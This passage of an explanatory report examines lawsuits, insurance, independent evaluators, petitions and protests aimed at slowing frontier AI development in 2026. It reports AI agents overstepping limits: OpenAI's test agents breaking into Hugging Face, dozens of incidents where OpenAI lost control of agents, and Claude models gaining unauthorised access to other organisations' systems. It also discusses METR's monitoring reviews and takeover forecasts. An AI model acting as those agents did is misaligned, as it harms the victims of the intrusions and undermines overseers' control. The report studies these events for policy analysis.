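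Another lawsuit, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, did produce new testimony. At the trial in spring 2026, the former director Tasha McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman, and Greg Brockman had to read aloud from his diary. Florida quoted both within weeks.

Even if the allegation about testing is true, it is hard to connect to the deaths. OpenAI has admitted that an update made GPT-4o too eager to agree with users, but the company released that update in late April 2025, almost a year after the model's launch and two weeks after Raine died. Longer testing in May 2024 could not have caught a fault in that update, though it might have shown how the original model behaved in long conversations with distressed people.

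### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies causing the harm. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he started using the chatbot.

OpenAI also relies on free speech as a defence. A man who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025 had allegedly planned the attack with ChatGPT's help, and a victim's widow has sued OpenAI. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the company invoked the First Amendment and that she replied it does not shield the company's conduct. If courts accept this defence, it could protect much of what a chatbot writes, but it would be less useful to a developer whose agents broke into someone's computers.

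OpenAI has told the states that no system can be perfect, that it has built protections for teenagers that many rivals lack, and that rules should cover the whole industry. The last point makes some economic sense, because a suit against one developer slows only that developer, but it is weaker as a legal argument. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court said that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

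### Asking courts to stop development

Florida's suit makes ten claims and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The parties spent the first months disputing where to hold the case, until a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state also has a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to Rinkerman's (2026) article on chatbot liability.

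On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". No ruling on the request is known.

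Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. Seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, so the pressure does not come only from politicians who usually favour regulation. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of endangering children and misleading adults about safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

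On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and they list recursive self-improvement among the unlawful ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that California's highest court has accepted before. They still have to persuade a judge that research can be unlawful before it has caused the harm they fear.

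California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later over the attack on Hugging Face. He blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). He calls the company a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the public shares, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

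Bonta says that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

### Character.AI

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters. Character.AI announced new protections for minors the same day. Two Texas families sued in December, and within days the company introduced a separate, more restricted model for users under 18.

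In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. More families sued in September. In October Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, and it did so by late November. The company was under pressure from the government as well as from the lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry, and two senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

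Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, roughly 3% of its former billion-dollar valuation. The sale still needs court approval. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy.

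Character.AI gave up a whole group of users before any trial, the largest change that harm lawsuits have helped bring about at an AI company. But it was no longer competing to build the most advanced models. Google had hired its founders and licensed its technology in August 2024, after which Character.AI relied more on other companies' models. Its case is therefore evidence about how lawsuits affect chatbot design, but provides little evidence about how they affect the pace of training.

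### Changes before any judgment

| Suits | Stage in early December 2026 | What the defendant changed first | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families against Character.AI, from October 2024 | Several settled | Separate model for minors, then no open-ended chat for them | Product design |
| Families against OpenAI, from August 2025 | No known verdict | Parental controls in September 2025; GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 | Product design |
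| Florida against OpenAI, June 2026 | In state court | ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 | Product design |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | Pending | Nothing known since the suits | None |
| Nonprofits against five developers, November 2026 | Pending | Nothing known to result from the suit | None |
| California against OpenAI, November 2026 | Pending | More isolated test environments and extra monitoring, before the suit | Research security |

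Most of these changes did not affect the speed of development. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens before the eight states sued, and the Associated Press notes that all their allegations may concern events before its release. The product may still be unsafe, because the watchdog Common Sense Media found in October that some of its protections did not work as intended. GPT-4o was 21 months old when OpenAI removed it, and newer models had already replaced it for nearly all users.

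OpenAI's autumn decisions are the closest thing to evidence that lawsuits or insurance have affected the pace of AI development. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Florida asked for its injunction, but *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) noted at the time that the company had already paused training, so the request can't have caused the pause. However, Florida's original suit and California's investigation were already under way, and they would have given OpenAI more to lose from releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests. OpenAI did not mention the suits when it explained the cancellation.

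### Small fines, large settlements

The amount at stake in California depends on how the court counts violations, because the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted only the 80 or so incidents, the two OpenAI defendants would owe at most about $400,000 in total. That is about four minutes of revenue at $50 billion a year, the upper limit that Morningstar's estimate implies for OpenAI in 2026. If the court counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Under Florida's higher penalty, the same count would come to $10 billion. Judges can award much less than the maximum.

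Meta's $18 billion settlement equals about a month of its revenue. The same settlement would cost OpenAI more than four months of revenue, so it would hurt a young AI company much more than an established one. But Meta settled with nearly every state, while only ten have sued OpenAI. Meta also agreed to add child-safety measures and quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

### Insurers step back

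Insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risks rather than price them. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026.

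Insurers can usually spread losses because houses in different cities rarely burn down on the same day, but a fault in one widely used AI model could cause thousands of losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 10,000 losses.

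Some insurance against AI risks is available. OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than 2% of Meta's settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic had also considered setting aside investors' money for claims. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, working through the startup Armilla, offer businesses that use AI policies against losses from a faulty chatbot. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own safety standard as part of insuring them.

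Insurance exclusions remove one possible check on speed, although no insurer is known to have delayed a frontier model. A developer that pays its own claims has no insurer to question its launch date. But exclusions may strengthen the customer pressure that Tsoy modelled, because businesses that use AI would bear more of the losses.

### Harm too large to pay for

Courts usually act slowly and after someone has been hurt. Raine's parents sued 15 months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, by which time the company had released GPT-5. Plaintiffs must also show that the product caused the harm, which is difficult when a person was already ill or when a criminal made the final decision, and it is even harder to show that shorter testing caused the harm.

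The biggest gap in liability concerns catastrophes. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $1.5 trillion, victims could recover at most 15% of their losses, and shareholders would ignore the rest when they weighed the risk. In the worked race between two firms, damages equal to the prize cut the risk of failure from 33% to 17%, but if the firm at fault could pay only a tenth of that sum, the risk would fall only to 30%. Character.AI's bankruptcy is a small example, since people with claims against a bankrupt company often share whatever money is left.

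In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example above, $8.5 trillion of harm would go unpaid. If a developer could expect 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, an extra $8.5 billion in damages for each accident would make it liable for the full risk before a catastrophe happened.

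Present US law would not allow awards like that. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a break-in that did $1 million of damage would usually support less than $10 million in punitive damages. Legislators could try to change the rules, but courts would still have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. Two experts who disagreed tenfold about those odds would arrive at damages that differed by the same factor.

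Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer assesses the risk before release and can pay for harm afterwards. The United States already requires this for nuclear power. Each reactor's operator must buy $500 million of cover and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, so the worst accidents are still largely uninsured. An AI rule without a cap could be much stricter, because developers could not legally release a model if no insurer would sell the required cover.

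## What independent researchers, employees, campaigners and the public have achieved

Judges and insurers can respond only to dangers they know about, and many dangers arise inside developers before any product goes on sale. Outsiders occasionally discover a danger before the developer does. Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). But Hugging Face was the victim of the break-in, and an outsider trying to find a danger before it does damage needs access that the developer can refuse.

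### What METR found at Anthropic

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks its models had posed up to mid-July. The report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). METR then examined the company's reasoning.

In October, METR gave its verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led it to think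 that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If models are safe because their capabilities are limited, that safety disappears as they improve. The review therefore supports slower development more than its reassuring headline suggests. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it didn't remove anything.

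METR had much greater access for two documents it published on 5 November about AI's role in building its own successors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for this danger. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

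That explanation exposes a problem for any joint slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms find it easier to hold back when they can see one another's progress, but the details that would prove a rival's progress may also help others catch up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what it had to leave out, but a rival would have to take those conclusions on trust.

METR's work has changed what Anthropic discloses. In May METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the public version to change. In August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that its own search for security incidents had missed, which showed a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment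 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other case as serious.

None of these reviews is known to have delayed a model. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days for its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluator in that position can tell the public something about a model but cannot delay its release.

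### Six evaluators with desks

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices as embedded evaluators, with company equipment and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

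METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up its veto. The company can still demand redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The categories include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the terms. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. A company that used a redaction to hide an embarrassing finding would therefore risk a public complaint.

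By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially. METR takes no cash from developers and assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR accepts free use of developers' models, which is worth money. It also acknowledges that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

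Gyges also traces the sources of METR's donations. Ten million dollars came from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. An accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would normally have to decline the audit.

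METR's reviews seem impartial, since METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and questioned whether a threshold had been crossed. They do not prove that METR is impartial, however, because in both October and November it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when embedded evaluators tell a developer that a model is too dangerous to train, and Anthropic could ignore such a warning.

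METR also has only about 35 employees, so a team of six at each of the five main developers outside China would take nearly all of them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators also need the right expertise and repeatable methods, and may need a model's weights to reproduce a test. She added that testing a model without its surrounding software can miss what it does as an agent, because better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

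Four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from agents that developers use internally. In September METR, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, briefed a committee of the US House of Representatives on incidents in which developers lost control of AI.

In early December 2026, the embedded team still needed Anthropic's permission to be there. The company, which is one of those such evaluators would assess, has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support them, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence.

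### Employees who sign and employees who leave

Employees already have much of the access that outsiders have to negotiate for. The petition "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei.

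Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text of the petition, which warns that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The petition asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" to slow that process. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later.

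It is unusual for so many senior scientists at rival companies to agree in public that they might need to slow down. But the petition put little pressure on their employers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, OpenAI had helped with the wording, and one of the signatories, Amodei, runs Anthropic. Its claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone also gave managers a reason to wait for the government.

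The staff letter that helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023 was much more effective, because the signatories threatened to leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and a few resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported.

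A company can refuse a contract on its own, and staff can tell whether it has done so. A demand to slow down is vaguer, and many of the people best placed to make it believe that their employer would lose to competitors if it agreed. They also own shares whose value depends on growth. No demand for slower development has yet come with a threat like the one in 2023.

Resignations deprive an employer of skilled people, but they don't necessarily slow the industry. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on aligning very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. Such a move may reward the more careful company, as Amodei's "race to the top" predicts, but it also leaves fewer cautious people at the company that needs them most. The fear of resignations may matter more than the resignations themselves, if Andrew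 Freedman of Fathom was right that OpenAI's summer pause kept some researchers from leaving.

Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after the news site Vox exposed it.

California's SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They can report a grave danger to state or federal authorities, or to a manager who can deal with it, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower laws, which mainly protect reports of lawbreaking, and cutting a test short is usually legal. SB 53 doesn't cover talking to a newspaper, which is how the public learned that OpenAI had cut its testing time.

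### Letters and marches

The best-known public appeal for a slowdown came out in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked developers to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the start, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The total later passed 30,000.

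No major developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Musk had founded an AI company that same month. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a concession and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. The letter did lead politicians and journalists to discuss a pause seriously, though this effect is harder to measure.

In October 2025 the same institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed the call within a few months, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The proposed ban has no end date, and critics may think its conditions for lifting are impossible to meet. The bill that Bernie Sanders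 and Greg Casar introduced eleven months later has a similar aim, but Congress has not passed it.

Some campaigners have taken their demands to the companies' offices. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other main developers did the same. In January 2026 Hassabis cautiously supported a joint pause, which was close to what Trazzi had asked for. But he made no commitment, and he may already have held that view before the hunger strike. A "Stop the AI Race" march followed in San Francisco on 11 July, and NPR used it to illustrate *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026).

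Detailed criticism can get a more specific reply than a march. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed actions by Anthropic that he thought contradicted its call for pacing. They included computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a letter to Congress that blamed its models' break-ins on a configuration error rather than misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's long public answer. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, a draft bill, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". He defended the computing deals as ordinary business that predated the call for pacing.

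Calvin therefore got Anthropic to make admissions about its past statements but not about its spending. A company can change its statements more easily than its spending, and one that markets itself as responsible has a reputation to protect.

### Residents who can refuse a building permit

Local opponents can block or delay a data centre without the developer's agreement, because a council can refuse to rezone land and residents can challenge the council's approval in court. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted 20 US data centre projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. The energy news service Heatmap found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Those 25 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of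 five nuclear reactors.

The $98 billion equals about 13% of what Morningstar expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to spend on capital projects in 2026. This comparison overstates the opponents' effect because a project's total cost is spread over several years and many of the projects counted were only delayed.

Delaying a data centre does not necessarily delay a model. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre known as Project Blue, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The company behind it kept the site and pursued the project outside the city's jurisdiction. An AI developer can train its next model elsewhere, so local refusals slow the industry only if they become common enough to make computing scarce. Developers order capacity years in advance, so any effect on the pace of AI would be delayed.

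Many opponents of data centres want lower electricity bills, quieter neighbourhoods or enough water, and have no view on how fast AI should advance. A company can meet those demands and still build its data centre by paying for its own power plant or choosing a remote site.

If local opposition did make computing scarce, it would affect every developer that needed new capacity, so none would have to fear slowing down alone. That is an advantage over a petition aimed at a single company. But scarcity would not necessarily make AI safer, because in the Chicago race model a shortage of computing can make AI less safe when only a few firms compete.

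### What people tell pollsters

Americans have said fairly consistently in polls that they would accept slower AI. Gallup asked about the trade-off directly in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China. The Pew Research Center measured general unease, and the Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll about superhuman AI.

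| Survey | Dates | US adults | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April and May 2025 | 3,128 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed |
| Pew | June 2025 | 5,023 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
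| Future of Life Institute | September and October 2025 | 2,000 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never; 5% supported fast, unregulated development |

Gallup's result is the most useful of the three because its question included a downside and the organisation that paid for the survey worries about losing to China. The Future of Life Institute had just drafted its call for a ban, so it had an interest in the answer. Pew didn't ask about speed, and people can worry about AI because of jobs, privacy or schoolwork. All three surveys predate the break-in at Hugging Face, so they don't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

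Even Gallup's question leaves out the costs that respondents might notice most. According to Axios, shares tied to AI make up about 40% of the US stock market and a record one-third of the country's wealth. Someone who favours slower development in a survey may feel differently if it shrinks their pension. Polls also tend to be better at measuring which side people take than how much they care, and legislators respond to voters who care.

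In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility regulator by wide margins, after campaigns about rising electricity bills that often criticised data centres. The result gave politicians elsewhere a reason to think that opposing data centres could win votes. It is poor evidence of what voters think about the pace of AI development, since they could have supported the winners and still wanted better models next year.

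It is not yet clear whether the issue of AI changed how people voted in the midterm elections of November 2026. The evidence from the campaign, including the industry's spending on both sides, is mostly about what candidates and donors believed. Those beliefs can affect legislation even if they are wrong. Showing an effect on voters would require, for example, interviewing the same people before and after the campaign, or comparing districts where candidates campaigned on AI with similar districts where they did not.

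### Did campaigners change the companies' minds?

The events of 2026 came so close together that almost any of them could seem to have caused the next:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause |
| 11 July | Campaigners march in San Francisco |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
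| 18 August | OpenAI describes its two-week pause in some training |
| 1 September | Anthropic reveals that it had also paused some training |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development, and other chief executives agree |
| 3 November | The United States holds its midterm elections |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next pretraining run |

Anthropic called for a pause in June, before both the march and the petition, so neither can have caused that call. The petition probably didn't cause OpenAI's pause in training either, because Altman blamed the pause on the break-in and was already talking about the pause the day after the petition appeared.

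Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September, and neither was pressure from campaigners. He mentioned the 2023 proposal for a pause only to dismiss it. He did take the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' petition, though he had signed that petition himself. Executives also have a motive to leave campaigners out of such accounts, since admitting that pressure works invites more of it.

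A comparison with 2023 suggests the same conclusion. Campaigners had a famous letter and tens of thousands of signatures that year, but there had been no serious accident and no developer paused. Two developers did pause in 2026, after an accident. The difference between companies also suggests this conclusion. Employees of Google and Meta signed the petition too, but neither company is known to have delayed a model in response. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both slowed down, had each disclosed break-ins by their own models.

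This evidence is thin because it rests on four companies that differ in many other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic also have more to gain from seeming careful, since they depend on investors and were both considering a stock market listing. AI was also far more capable in 2026 than in 2023, which could explain both the accident and the greater alarm.

Internal records would be the best way to separate these causes. If managers were discussing a pause before the break-in, and citing the risk of resignations or a hostile Congress, outside pressure mattered more than the public timetable suggests. If the discussion began only when engineers saw what the agents had done, it mattered less. The lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually make such records public. Campaigners could also test their effect on politicians by running advertisements in randomly chosen districts and comparing how legislators from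 those districts and from the others later vote.

Neither test would capture slower influence. Axios observed that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres led the movement for a slowdown before company founders and chief scientists took it up. By the time the agents escaped, outsiders had spent more than three years arguing about pauses, and METR already had people who could investigate. The accident may have persuaded executives that they needed a plan, but much of its content came from campaigners and researchers.

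## What extra time buys and what it costs

Whatever led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, their delays help only if people use the time to make AI safer. The delays also mean that useful products arrive later and rivals may get ahead. People disagree about how much the delays help and how much they hurt.

### How long careful work takes

Anthropic has recently replaced its main public model every 69 to 84 days. Across the industry, new leading models were already appearing about that often two years ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists four reasoning models that led its capabilities index in turn between September 2024 and April 2025, on average 72 days apart.

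Some safety work can be done in a gap of that length. METR had ten business days for its own tests of Mythos 5.1. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported the results on 1 May. Anthropic allowed at least six weeks to improve security and alignment before its next training run.

Other work takes as long as the gap or longer. Testers were still finding dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 after two months. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report 67 days after the report came out, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model.

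Laws take even longer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. At its recent rate, Anthropic would release about seven models in that time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. A few weeks' delay can give engineers time to fix a known fault, but it gives the public hardly any time to decide how AI should develop.

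### Why a year or two might be enough

Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability because he thinks today's models, unlike those of 2023, are worth studying. In his September essay, he compares alignment research on the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

This argument is persuasive for experiments. The Hugging Face break-in gave investigators a record of agents acting together, which no 2023 model could have produced. But legislators and security engineers can make progress without a dangerous model to study. If AI had reached the same point a year later, and New York had still passed its law on the same date, the law would have been in force before the break-in.

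Amodei's argument also requires the danger to be close, since otherwise it might be better to save the delay for later. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, though it would not have been surprised if that pace were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. After reading METR's estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

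*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These forecasts all followed the same METR report, so they don't independently confirm one another.

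For a delay to help, developers would also have to spend the extra time on safety. Anthropic has moved staff to alignment work, but a delay doesn't force a company to do that. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without access to the company's plans.

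*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for how developers use the extra time. Each developer would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so it would gain little by passing off capabilities research as safety work.

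Amodei's most important claim is that a year or two of such work would greatly reduce the risk. In November he went further and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

### Why others want many years

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that a sufficient slowdown probably requires an agreement between the two countries.

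He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes an agreement in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also make developers more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

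Part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each year of safety work halves it. After two years it would be 5%, which many people would call a big improvement. Getting it down to 0.1% would take almost eight years. So Amodei could be right that two years would help a great deal, and Lifland could also be right that two years would not make the risk very small.

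### How six weeks become two or three days

Lifland used a computer model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the model. The model forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, when it will take over the rest of AI research, and how quickly superintelligence will follow. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the group runs the model with many different values, compares progress with and without the delay, and takes the middle result.

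Anthropic recovers most of the six weeks because its staff keep doing research and refining existing models. It can also release later models on the original schedule.

A calculation much cruder than the group's model gives a similar figure. Suppose the delayed AI model would have made Anthropic's research 7% faster. In 42 days without it, researchers would get as much done as in about 39 days with it, a loss of less than three days of progress.

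Limits on pretraining have the same weakness even if every company accepts them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think post-training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies could manipulate the measure, since a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable.

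A wait before using each new model in research has a larger effect because it applies to every generation. The AI Futures Project's model gives these estimates:

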